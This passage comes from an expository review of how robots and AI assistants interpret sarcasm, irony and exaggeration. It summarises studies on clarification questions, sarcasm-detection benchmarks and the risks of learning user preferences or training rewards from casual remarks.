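Answers can be sarcastic too. An owner who has just watched a cup break may reply, "No, I was hoping you'd do the plates next." If one answer in ten is misleading, the value of asking at 57 per cent falls from about 1.1 to 0.6. A plainly worded question, such as "Should I do it differently next time?", might draw fewer sarcastic answers, but the robot should still treat the answer as uncertain evidence.

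People seem to follow a rougher version of the same rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to imagine instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Any doubt about what the speaker meant raised the rated likelihood of asking a question by about 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but high uncertainty raised it no more than low uncertainty did. Making the possible mistake more serious, such as smashing down the wrong door instead of opening the wrong cabinet, added only about 4.5 points. In a separate experiment on answering questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?", 125 people were more likely to reply with a question of their own when the customer's tastes were unclear and the list of options was long.

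Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes the comparison explicitly. Before each step, a language model lists the user's possible intentions, predicts how the user would answer a question, and estimates how much the answer would improve the assistant's next action. On a set of household tasks, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, against 44 per cent for a system trained specifically to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also outperformed an assistant that always asked by about 6 percentage points.

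When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, the assistant inferred that asking first often had no benefit. This applies to mistakes with playlists, but not to mistakes with photographs that can't be undone. The users in these tests were language models playing people, and the method assumes that they answer the questions they are asked. A real user might correct the assistant sarcastically, with a remark such as "Oh, wonderful, more of the same", which the assistant would also have to interpret.

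How much a question burdens the owner also depends on what else the owner is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents working on several tasks that share one human, where searching for missing information on one task instead of asking leaves the human free to help with the others.

### The speaker's history

A robot can ask fewer questions by learning which speakers it needs to question. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested this with a block-building game and two simulated speakers, who both sometimes left out a colour or a number. The builder could always infer the missing detail from context when the speaker was Pragmatic Pia, for example by using the same colour as before. With Literal Lisa, only the words themselves were reliable, and the natural guess was wrong for 8 of her 12 vague instructions.

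Builders earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. A competent builder who asked was therefore guaranteed 5 points, while one who guessed earned 10 − 20*p* on average, where *p* is the chance of a mistake. Asking scored better on average when *p* was above 25 per cent. A builder who knew the speakers would always ask Lisa about vague instructions and never ask Pia.

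| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the three models adapted much. GPT-5.1 almost never asked, and Gemini asked both speakers about nearly every vague instruction. Always making the natural guess would lose 40 points over Lisa's 12 vague instructions, while always asking would gain 60. With Pia, guessing would gain 120 points and asking only 60.

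The models detected at least some of the difference. When Bila and colleagues asked for confidence ratings instead, GPT-5.1's average rating on vague instructions was 0.6 points lower for Lisa on a four-point scale, and Gemini's was 0.28 lower. In a related experiment with people, those who asked any questions did so in 37.1 per cent of trials with the unreliable speaker and 27.5 per cent with the reliable one, although nobody answered them. All three models are about a year old and newer ones may do better, but the result shows that a learner can detect an unusual speaker and still fail to change its behaviour.

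Because Lisa is not sarcastic, a robot should take her more literally than it would take most people. Her household may also include someone who says "Great job" whenever something goes wrong, so the robot needs a separate record of how each person speaks.

### Voice, face and posture

A robot with a camera and a microphone can also take into account how its owner says something. In *MuVaC*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a system to detect sarcasm from words, voice, facial expressions and posture in 690 scenes from television shows, half of them sarcastic. It classified 86.9 per cent correctly, compared with 64.3 per cent for BERT, an older language model that was given only the words.

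The two systems differ in many ways, so the extra cues don't account for the whole gap. Removing the facial and posture features gives a better idea of their value. On these scenes, it lowered F1 from 88.0 to 82.7. F1 combines the share of sarcastic remarks a system finds with the share of its flagged remarks that are sarcastic. On a larger collection of 1,202 scenes, removing the features lowered F1 by only one point.

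The system's accuracy fell to 77.4 per cent when it was trained on other shows and tested on *Friends*. This test is closer to what a robot would face in a new home, where it has never heard the residents speak. The drop suggests that familiarity with a speaker helps, although *Friends* also has its own style of humour, which may explain part of the drop.

Sarcasm is also much rarer at home than in this collection. The published scores for *Friends* imply that the system detects 79 per cent of sarcastic remarks and wrongly flags about 24 per cent of sincere ones. If 8 per cent of an owner's remarks were sarcastic, only about 22 per cent of the remarks the system flagged would be sarcastic.

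A robot that reversed the meaning of every flagged remark would therefore make things worse, but one that used the flag as evidence could still benefit. A flag is about 3.3 times as likely after a sarcastic remark as after a sincere one. Suppose the robot has heard "Great job" and thinks there is a 57 per cent chance that the owner liked the outcome. If the system flags the owner's tone and expression as sarcastic, the probability falls to about 29 per cent. If it doesn't, the probability rises to about 83 per cent, almost exactly the level at which repeating the outcome becomes worthwhile.

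These figures come from actors performing scripted jokes, usually with exaggerated delivery. Sarcasm in a flat voice would be harder to detect, so the robot should not treat the absence of a flag as strong evidence that its owner was sincere.

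## How well do language models interpret irony, sarcasm and hyperbole?

An assistant that reads typed messages can't hear the user's voice or see their face, so it must interpret remarks from the words and what it knows about the situation. At least one language model released in 2026 does this about as well as people when tested on short scenes, but the usual tests cover only part of what a preference learner needs.

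*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), a collection of sarcastic remarks sorted by type, gives the example "Sure, I'd love to stay late again — who needs weekends?" Detection means labelling this remark as sarcastic. Interpretation means working out that the speaker doesn't want to stay late. Preference inference means estimating how much the speaker minds, and perhaps whether extra pay would change that. A system can detect the sarcasm without identifying what the speaker meant, or interpret the remark correctly without determining whether the speaker is mildly annoyed or about to resign.

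### What the speaker meant

In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested eight models on interpretation in English and Mandarin Chinese. Each irony question describes a scene that ends in an ironic remark and offers four possible meanings. Some scenes come from PragMega, the collection that PragMega+ extends. The researchers adapted these for Chinese readers instead of translating them word for word. The other scenes come from television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* for English and *My Own Swordsman* for Chinese. Ten native speakers of each language answered the television questions.

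The table gives the percentage of irony questions that people and four of the models answered correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash date from 2026, and the other two are older.

| | PragMega, English | PragMega, Chinese | Television, English | Television, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.3 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.0 | 81.3 | 85.0 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.3 | 76.0 | 50.0 | 85.0 |
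| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 | 35.0 |
| Native speakers | | | 85.0 | 90.0 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher than the native speakers in both languages, even with its built-in reasoning switched off or turned down as far as possible. This shows that missing irony is no longer a general weakness of language models. It doesn't show that the model is better than people, because the test used 20 television scenes per language, so a single scene is worth five points.

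*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested models with multiple-choice questions. According to Cao and colleagues, those models fell furthest behind people on irony, humour and remarks that break Grice's maxims.

The English PragMega scenes and the television scripts were online before the 2026 models came out, so a model might have seen them in training. Cao and colleagues replaced the characters' names and condensed the television scenes to make them harder to recognise. Gemini 3.5 Flash did almost as well on the newly adapted Chinese scenes as on the English ones, which suggests that memorisation doesn't explain much of its score.

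The weaker models often took irony literally. On average, the eight models chose the literal meaning in about 25 per cent of their answers to the English television questions and 36 per cent of their answers to the Chinese ones, compared with about 7 and 2 per cent for people. The models' averages include several small models and don't describe Gemini 3.5 Flash, which missed only about one television scene in 20.

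Cao and colleagues also asked the models to think about the speaker's beliefs and intentions before answering. Literal readings then made up a smaller share of the errors, whereas a general request to reason step by step slightly increased their share. But on the PragMega scenes, the remaining errors shifted towards other wrong meanings. A robot could similarly realise that "Lovely music" is a complaint but switch the music off, although its owner only wanted it quieter. Gemini 3.5 Flash's average over all the tasks fell slightly with both prompts.

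The irony questions have an important gap because the literal meaning is always wrong. A model that interpreted every remark as ironic could answer every question correctly but would misinterpret every sincere compliment.

### Sincere remarks that look sarcastic

Detection tests usually include sincere remarks, so they can reveal when a model mistakes sincerity for irony as well as when it misses irony. Recent models have done much worse on one such test. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) asked models whether single sentences from Romanian news sites were satirical or factual. They removed the names of people, places and organisations, and translated parts of each sentence into English, German, French or Italian to imitate how Romanians abroad mix languages.

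GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59.1 on 391 satirical and factual sentences that human reviewers had approved. The scores are F1 averaged over the two types of sentence, and random guessing would score about 50. Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, scored 61.8, or 72.6 after the researchers trained it on labelled examples.

These results are consistent with the high scores on irony, because the test removes most of the context a reader would use to recognise satire. A sentence about a minister opening a bridge may be news or satire, depending on which minister and which bridge it describes. The gain from training also suggests that part of the task is learning how these particular news sites write satire. The labels apply to news sentences, so the results are weak evidence of how well GPT-6 would understand its own user.

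Mixing languages made some older models more likely to mistake factual sentences for satire. Gemma 3 27B wrongly flagged 76 per cent of factual sentences in plain Romanian and 98 per cent when the researchers had translated words at random. GPT-5 mini flagged 26 to 30 per cent however the researchers mixed the languages, but it missed more satire in the mixed sentences. If the same happens in conversation, some assistants may misread sincere remarks as satire when they come from people who switch languages as their families do.

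*The Register Gap* (2026), which proposes a way of analysing Nigerian public discourse, points out that switching from Standard English to Pidgin can itself mark a remark as sarcastic. A Nigerian user's "well done" might therefore be sincere or sarcastic depending on the language of the sentence around it. Sarcasm detectors trained only on English from other countries would have had no chance to learn this.

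A model can also recognise that a remark is hostile but misjudge the kind of hostility. *SarcasTraps* (2026), a study of Turkish hate-speech detection, tested two language models on 107 sarcastic texts that were not hateful. Of these, 77 were wrongly labelled hateful by at least one model, and 46 by both. Many were political comments or criticism. Smaller classifiers trained for the task tended to make the opposite error, missing sarcastic hate speech. A preference learner that mistakes mockery of a policy for hatred of a group seriously misreads what the speaker wants, even if it correctly recognises that the feeling is negative.

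### Matching people at detection

In *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, Gole and Miranskyy (2025) used comments from Reddit's politics forum. Reddit users often add "/s" to a comment to mark it as sarcastic, so the labels come from the writers. Half of the 3,406 test comments were sarcastic. Five people who had judged such comments for an earlier study were right 83 per cent of the time on average.

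Gole and Miranskyy trained 216 versions of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on labelled comments. The best version matched the human average. An untrained GPT-4 was right 70 per cent of the time, but its errors were lopsided. Write *t* for the share of sarcastic comments a model finds and *f* for the share of sincere comments it wrongly flags. When half the comments are sarcastic,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{t + 1 - f}{2} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2t}{1 + t + f}$$

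Solving these equations for the published scores gives approximate values for *t* and *f*.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Sarcastic comments found | Sincere comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B chat, untrained | 51% | 0.67 | nearly all | nearly all |
| GPT-4, untrained | 70% | 0.75 | 90% | 50% |
| Llama 2 13B, trained | 83.5% | 0.834 | 83% | 16% |

GPT-4 missed few of the sarcastic comments but also called half of the sincere ones sarcastic. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Don’t you get it?!* (2026), a news item about this research, the untrained model behind ChatGPT found about 70 per cent of the sarcastic comments. That figure is actually the model's accuracy on all comments, and the mistake hides how often the model called sincere comments sarcastic.

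Those false alarms would matter more in ordinary conversation. If 8 per cent of remarks were sarcastic, only about 14 per cent of the remarks GPT-4 flagged would be sarcastic, compared with about 31 per cent for the trained model. Political comments on Reddit differ from remarks to an assistant, so the figures for an assistant could be better or worse.

Training made the Llama model worse at everything else, so it couldn't serve as a chatbot. Miranskyy suggests running it alongside a larger model and having it warn the larger model when a comment seems sarcastic. That is a sensible use of a detector with many false alarms, as long as the warning leads the larger model to reconsider what the comment means instead of automatically reversing its meaning.

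A model can score highly at detecting sarcasm without understanding it. On the same Reddit comments, a classifier that only counted pairs of neighbouring words had already reached 77 per cent, seven points more than GPT-4. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) reports a similar result on two other collections, where a classifier based on word frequencies had F1 scores of 0.66 and 0.73 and a neural network had 0.69 and 0.79. People on a particular forum tend to be sarcastic about the same topics in the same phrases, so a classifier can learn to detect these without interpreting what the writer meant.

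### Looking harder for sarcasm

Gao and colleagues asked five models to sort remarks from 690 television scenes into seven types of sarcasm, such as deadpan, polite and self-deprecating, or to label them as not sarcastic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning scored highest, at 57.1 per cent. Half the scenes contain no sarcasm, so a model that always answered "not sarcastic" would score 50 per cent, and some of the models did worse.

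The types overlap, and some are hard for people to identify too. An additional trained reader agreed with the official label for only 39 per cent of "brooding" remarks, the type that includes the complaint about weekends. But the type can matter for learning preferences. Somebody who says "Oh yeah, I'm a genius" after failing a test is criticising themselves, and an assistant that takes this as a complaint about its own work will change the wrong thing.

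Gao and colleagues tried to improve the results by asking the models to compare the emotion of the situation with the emotion of the words. With this prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 50 per cent of deadpan remarks and 33 per cent of polite sarcasm, up from 33 and 10 per cent with step-by-step reasoning. However, its accuracy on remarks that weren't sarcastic dropped from 91 to 66 per cent, which a designer who tuned the prompt only on sarcastic remarks would miss.

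In one scene, Raj has caught his friend Howard lying about a dog walk and, after a joke about a "Liars' Lane", calls him a "big liar". All five models labelled the remark obnoxious sarcasm. It is playful, but Raj does think Howard is lying, so taking the remark to mean its opposite would be wrong. The models seem to have treated exaggeration and insults as signs of sarcasm, although people can use both while meaning what they say.

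Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, split the comparison into separate steps. One copy of a language model rates how positive the words are, *M*, from −1 to +1. Another imagines a situation in which somebody might say them, and a third rates how positively an average member of society would view that situation, *E*. The program then calculates

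$$D = M - E$$

Another copy judges whether the speaker seems to intend sarcasm. A simple statistical model combines this judgment with the size of *D* and with whether *M* and *E* point in opposite directions.

If the imagined situation is a broken cup, "Great job" might get an *M* of +0.8 and an *E* of −0.8, so *D* would be 1.6, a strong sign of sarcasm. But if Ann, whose migraines make her hate sunshine, calls a sunny day terrible, *M* might be −0.9 and *E* +0.8. *D* would then be even larger, at 1.7, although she means what she says. The method is biased towards typical preferences because *E* describes what most people would think and leaves out what this speaker is known to like.

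The steps improved detection only slightly. Across three collections of online comments, the full method was right 75.0 per cent of the time, compared with 73.1 per cent when the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, answered directly. The full method used a statistical model trained on labelled examples, which the direct answers did not, so this training could account for much of the gain. Three other ways of prompting GPT-4.1 mini to reason about contradictions and cues did slightly worse than asking it directly.

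### Exaggerated prices

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether language models interpret exaggerated prices as people do, using the kettles, watches and laptops from Kao and colleagues' experiments. Newer models have since replaced the three they tested (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and PILAPS has no category for hyperbole, so these results don't show what current models can do. The experiment is still useful because it separates the information a model has from how the model uses it.

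The researchers told each model what a buyer had said, such as "It cost $10,000", and asked how likely different actual prices were. The correlations between the models' answers and people's answers were only 0.37 to 0.53, because the models tended to take the number literally.

A later experiment tested whether the models simply lacked background knowledge by asking them how likely somebody was to buy an item at a given price, and how likely the buyer was to find that price expensive. Their answers correlated closely with people's (0.89 to 0.93 for prices and 0.78 to 0.97 for feelings). So the models had the information that kettles hardly ever cost $10,000, but often failed to use it when interpreting the remark.

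To check that the models' knowledge was sufficient, the researchers put each model's own estimates of prices and feelings into the RSA equations of Kao and colleagues. The results correlated with people's answers above 0.9 for all three models. This comparison somewhat favours the equations, because the researchers supplied the list of goals a speaker might have and adjusted two settings to fit the human data, one for the effort of saying numbers that aren't round and one for how extreme the probabilities were. They made no such adjustment to the models' direct answers. Even so, the direct answers didn't agree well with the models' own knowledge, as the highest correlation between a model's direct answers and the RSA results based on its estimates was 0.64.

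Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried to teach the reasoning with a worked example in which Anne says her new toaster cost $1,000. The prompt explains what she might want to convey and what toasters usually cost. Shorter versions explained only her goals or only the usual prices. The table shows how well each approach correlated with people's judgments of the true price.

| Approach | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
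|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Example explaining goals only | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Example explaining goals and prices | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Example explaining prices only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| RSA equations with the model's estimates of prices, feelings and what speakers would say | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| RSA equations with the model's estimates of prices and feelings | above 0.9 | above 0.9 | above 0.9 |

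Surprisingly, explaining prices alone worked better than explaining both prices and goals. But the two shorter examples had an advantage because they ask how likely it is that the toaster cost $50, which is the kind of question the models then had to answer. The full example instead ends by asking whether Anne thinks the toaster is expensive.

Comparing the two shorter examples is fairer because they ask the same question and give the same answer, 0.75. Explaining prices worked better for all three models. Similarly, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found that, for irony, most of the benefit came from the model's expectations about the scene and little from reasoning about what else the speaker could have said. The last two rows of the table also fit this pattern, because adding a model's own estimates of what speakers would say made the RSA results worse. The models probably had better information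 about kettles than about how people exaggerate.

But a shopping robot that can only work out the price doesn't know whether its owner minded paying it. When Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the models the true price and asked about the buyer's feelings, the models did poorly. GPT-4o-mini barely distinguished buyers who exaggerated from buyers who stated the true price, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unlike people, tended to answer that the exaggerating buyers minded less. Gemini 1.5 Pro did distinguish them, but overestimated how often buyers would mind. The researchers report the effect of the worked examples only for prices, so it is unclear whether they would have helped the models judge feelings.

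The models also interpreted round numbers more exactly than other numbers, the opposite of what people usually do, and strongly favoured exact readings of numbers like 50. They would treat an offer of $20 for the office coffee machine as more exact than an offer of $23.

### How strongly the speaker feels

None of these experiments tests whether a model can correctly judge how much a sarcastic or exaggerating person values something. Some other studies test parts of this problem, mostly on models from 2024 and 2025.

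Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026), in *CEI*, asked seven models to choose which of eight emotions a speaker felt. On 60 sarcastic scenes, the models were right 15 per cent of the time on average, barely above the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. The models may have understood the sarcasm better than this score suggests. In one scene, a programmer accidentally undoes most of a day's work and a teammate says, "Well, that went... great." The correct answer is sadness, so a model that chose anger would be marked wrong even though it had understood that the teammate was unhappy. The benchmark also counted unreadable replies as errors, and 37 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies across all the scenes were unreadable.

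The human ratings from this study are more informative. Three students rated each sarcastic speaker's feelings. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.47 on how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was, but only 0.26 on arousal, or how worked up the speaker was. If people can't agree on arousal, a model trained to match their ratings won't learn it reliably. A learner would do better to ask the speaker or watch what they do next.

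Models can also get the direction right and the strength wrong when remarks are sincere. Mühlenbernd (2026), in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, compared three models with 371 people who rated speakers on qualities such as competence and helpfulness. The speakers gave either an exact figure, such as "$500", or an approximate one, such as "about $500", to someone who either did or didn't need precision. For example, one speaker told either an insurance agent or a friend what a bicycle had cost.

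All three models reproduced the direction of all ten effects found in people, but not their size. Mühlenbernd measured each model's average error as a fraction of the human effect, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means the error was typically as large as the effect itself. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.39, Claude Sonnet 4 0.54 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.48.

Asking the models to consider what the speaker knew and wanted reduced Claude's error to 0.31 and Gemini's to 0.85. Asking them to consider what else the speaker could have said increased the errors to 0.72 and 2.09. Neither prompt changed GPT-4o-mini's error much. RSA models use both kinds of reasoning, so a designer who wants a language model to imitate an RSA model should test each kind separately. The ratings measure impressions of a speaker rather than preferences, but an error of this size in an inferred preference could lead a robot to risk breaking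 a vase to fetch a coffee.

A learner can also lose the strength of a preference when it turns words into numbers. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend more time on innovation, using ten words for how much more, from "slightly" to "drastically". The model then set the share of their time that should go to innovation. Tabach repeated each instruction 30 times.

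The ten words produced only five different typical answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50 per cent, "moderately" gave 45 per cent, and "dramatically" and "drastically" gave 70 per cent. So a user who asked for "moderately" more innovation would typically get less than one who asked for "slightly" more.

When Tabach also told the model the current share, that share usually affected the result more than the word did. If the architects already spent 75 per cent of their time on innovation, all ten words typically led to 80 per cent. If they already spent 89 per cent, the weak words led to small changes and several of the strong ones led to none. The model usually explained that the shares of all the tasks had to add up to 100 per cent.

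Tabach chose the order of the words without testing it on people, and studied only one model and one kind of decision. The instructions were sincere and unexaggerated. An assistant with the same habit could correctly interpret "I would kill for a coffee" as "I want one badly" and still store the same number for it as for a mild request.

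## What happens when casual remarks become training feedback or remembered preferences?

When an assistant misreads a sarcastic remark, the only harm is often one odd reply. The mistake lasts longer if the assistant stores the remark as a user preference, or if a developer trains the model on the conversation. Training can also spread the mistake to other users.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, learned from 3.1 million messages that people had sent to a chatbot called BlenderBot. In one version, they labelled the chatbot's message "good" if the person's next message had at least five words and a classifier judged its main emotion to be joy. They trained a second model to predict these labels and used it to pick the best of 20 possible replies. Crowdworkers preferred these replies to the original chatbot's by 9.5 percentage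 points. But a sarcastic message such as "Oh wow, you are so incredibly helpful" is long enough and sounds joyful, so this method could have labelled a useless answer "good".

### Labelling each reply

Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, had a language model label the replies to its own actions. They used a game in which a player describes three to five out of ten abstract shapes and the model has to select them, usually over several turns. The method has four steps:

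1. The researchers record each action, such as deselecting shape F and selecting shape G, with the conversation before it and the player's later messages.
2. A language model reads the conversation and labels the player's feedback positive or negative, or in some versions neutral. Its prompt explains that negative feedback often includes words like "no" and "undo", while positive feedback often includes "good", "yes", "correct" or "okay", or simply moves on.
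3. In some versions, a program converts the label into a reward of 1 for positive, 0 for neutral or −0.1 for negative. The most successful version keeps the positive examples and discards the rest.
4. The researchers train the model on the results and send it back to play with more people.

Suppose the model selects the wrong shape and the player types a sarcastic "good job". The prompt lists "good" as a sign of positive feedback, so the label will probably be positive, which would make the wrong selection an example to imitate. A language model can sometimes detect praise that doesn't fit the facts, but the one labeling this feedback receives only the text, not the shapes, so it can't distinguish the sarcastic remark from sincere praise for a correct selection.

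The second step therefore relies on the literal-truth assumption. Chen and colleagues argue that people can tell from such replies whether things are going well, even if they barely understand the task. That is true of plain speech, but recognising sarcasm often requires knowing how the task went.

The later steps make the mistake hard to undo. If the same situation came up ten times, and one player praised the wrong action sarcastically while nine complained about it plainly, the total reward would be

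$$1 - 9 \times 0.1 = 0.1$$

which is still positive. In the version that discards complaints, no number of them can cancel the sarcastic praise. The researchers also retrained that version on all the data collected so far after every round, so the bad example would return each time.

Even so, the method worked well in the game. Over six rounds, the model's success rate rose from 31 to 82 per cent, while the original model succeeded only 33 per cent of the time when the researchers redeployed it at the end. Human annotators checked a sample of the labels and found that over 90 per cent of the actions labelled positive had drawn positive or neutral reactions. But the main results don't measure sarcasm, and players had little reason to leave a sarcastic remark unexplained, because they still had to get the wrong shape deselected to win.

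*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to personal assistants. A judge model reads the user's reply several times, voting +1, 0 or −1 each time, and the majority decides the reward. Voting filters out random errors, but it doesn't help if the judge consistently misreads a joke. The system also looks for corrections it can turn into hints, such as "you should have checked the file first". A sarcastic "thanks, looks good" contains no correction, so the system can learn only from the vote.

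The users in their personalisation experiments were simulated. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), which builds on this system, likewise has GPT-4.1 play the user in conversations about maths problems. Simulated users probably won't test this weakness much unless researchers instruct them to be sarcastic.

### Learning from the message without a label

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* does without labels. After a user replies, the model receives the original request again, with the reply attached as a "future user message" that should guide its answer. A program then compares how probable each piece of the original answer is with and without the reply. Write *x* for the conversation up to the request, *y*<sub>i</sub> for the *i*-th word or part of a word in the answer, *y*<sub><i</sub> for the words before it, and *o* for the user's reply. The training signal is

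$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where π is the probability that the model gives to the word. Training makes words with a positive signal more likely and words with a negative signal less likely. In one example, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and informal words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative signals.

Suppose the user had instead replied with a sarcastic "Very professional." Say the model originally gave "Hey" a probability of 0.30 (the numbers here are invented). When it scores this first word again, its input includes the reply but not the email the reply is about, so it can't detect that the praise doesn't fit. It may treat the reply as a request for a professional email and lower the probability of "Hey" to 0.06. The signal is then log(0.06/0.30), or about −1.6, so the model learns to avoid "Hey", as the user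 wanted, without detecting the sarcasm. A method based on labels would probably have counted the reply as praise and reinforced "Hey".

This lucky result depends on the kind of irony. Ironic words often describe what the speaker had hoped for, as Sperber and Wilson's echo theory predicts, and a model that follows those words will move in the right direction. But a customer who says "Oh, I just love a third stopover" is describing what they hate. If the reply raises the probability of suggesting a third stopover from 0.10 to 0.30, the signal is about +1.1 and the model learns to suggest more of them. A bare "Great job" describes neither what the speaker wanted nor what they hate, so its effect is harder to predict. These are inferences from how the method works, since the paper doesn't test sarcastic replies.

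The literal-truth assumption is less visible here because the method has no list of positive words. It enters when the model takes the reply at face value as a guide to what the user wants. The paper's mathematical justification also assumes that users choose their replies in a particular way:

$$p(o \mid x, y) \propto p(o \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x, y, o)\big)$$

Here *r* is the user's reward, so people tend to send replies that lead the conversation somewhere they value. The proof also assumes that the model updates its answer in a way consistent with this rule. If both assumptions hold, the training signal on average equals the user's reward for the answer, minus a normalising term. The rule doesn't exclude sarcasm, but the model must accurately represent how its users talk, and a model that treats a sarcastic user's replies as sincere is misspecified. The paper calls its assumptions idealised.

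The method brought modest gains in tests. Training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 real conversations raised its score from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent on a test of general helpfulness and from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent on following instructions. Those conversations came from a collection filtered for signs of feedback. With unfiltered conversations, the scores were 50.7 and 84.5 per cent, and performance on hard maths and coding questions fell slightly.

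The method can also reverse what it has learned. When a simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. If a sarcastic user started speaking plainly, such a model would probably recover faster than Sumers and colleagues' Bayesian learner, which becomes more certain with every remark.

### How common and how noisy is the feedback?

For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 conversations from two public collections and marked every follow-up message that contained feedback. They counted direct complaints, rephrased requests and requests for more information as negative feedback. Positive feedback was rare. In LMSYS, where people mostly test and compare models, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback. In WildChat, which is closer to everyday use, 30 of 34 did. Overall, their counts give a share of 83 per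 cent, but another table in the paper implies 67 per cent, so the exact frequency is uncertain.

Automatic labelling was much less reliable for these messages than in the shape game. When GPT-4o-mini read whole conversations, only 26 per cent of the messages it labelled positive were positive, and it found only 32 per cent of the positive ones. For negative feedback, the figures were 30 and 58 per cent. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. Liu and colleagues give "Great job!" as an example of positive feedback, which can also be sarcastic. They had no category for sarcasm and didn't measure it, so we can't tell from their results how many of the errors came from irony.

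They also found that some LMSYS users praised a model, without irony, for complying with harmful requests, apparently to encourage it to continue. A learner that recognised every joke would still learn something from this praise that its developer didn't want.

Training on the feedback gave mixed results. When the researchers used only positive and negative labels from LMSYS, Vicuna-7B, an older open model, stayed at 6.09 on a test of short questions and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a test of longer, harder ones. They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers users had complained about, then trained models on the new versions. Using what the complaint said usually helped on the short questions, but it always led to worse results on the harder ones than having GPT-4o-mini answer from scratch.

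### A few sarcastic complaints among rare praise

If praise is rare, even a little sarcasm can make up a large part of what looks like praise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant receives 1,000 follow-up messages. Fifty are sincere praise, 400 are complaints and 550 are neither. If 5 per cent of the complaints are sarcastic remarks worded as praise, a literal learner will count 70 praises, of which 20 are complaints:

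$$\frac{20}{50 + 20} \approx 0.29$$

The learner correctly classifies the feedback as positive or negative in 430 of the 450 messages that contain it, about 96 per cent. Yet users disliked 29 per cent of the answers it counts as successes.

| Complaints worded as praise | Apparent praises | Share that are really complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 7% |
| 5% | 70 | 29% |
| 10% | 90 | 44% |
| 12.5% | 100 | 50% |

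Apparent complaints are much more trustworthy than apparent praise. Even if 5 per cent of the sincere praise took the form of friendly insults, fewer than 1 per cent of the apparent complaints would really be praise. But Chen and colleagues found that training on positive examples alone worked better than training on both positive and negative ones, presumably because a complaint rules out one action without showing which action was right. A developer who learned only from complaints to avoid sarcasm might therefore lose the more useful feedback.

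Their method also counts moving on to the next stage as positive. If the learner in this example counted all 550 neutral messages as positive, only 20 of its 620 positive examples, or about 3 per cent, would be sarcastic complaints. But it would also reward answers that users had silently given up on.

Another option is to discard praise that may be sarcastic, since a training set doesn't need every remark. The Llama model that Gole and Miranskyy trained on Reddit comments found about 83 per cent of sarcastic comments and wrongly flagged about 16 per cent of sincere ones. If it did as well here, discarding the flagged praise would leave about 42 sincere remarks and 3 sarcastic ones, reducing the share of complaints among the apparent praise from 29 to about 7 per cent.

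### Are complaints worth learning from?

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) disputes the view that users' feedback is too noisy to be useful. The researchers took good answers to 500 hard questions and had a model plant errors in them, for example by deleting the part of a database command that limited which accounts it would erase. Other models then tried to improve the answers, with or without simulated user feedback. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 examples of real feedback.

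| Problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real feedback | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real feedback | 26% | 53% |

A model labelled each problem as fixed or not fixed. Human annotators agreed closely with its labels on the planted errors but only weakly on the real feedback, so the last two rows are less certain.

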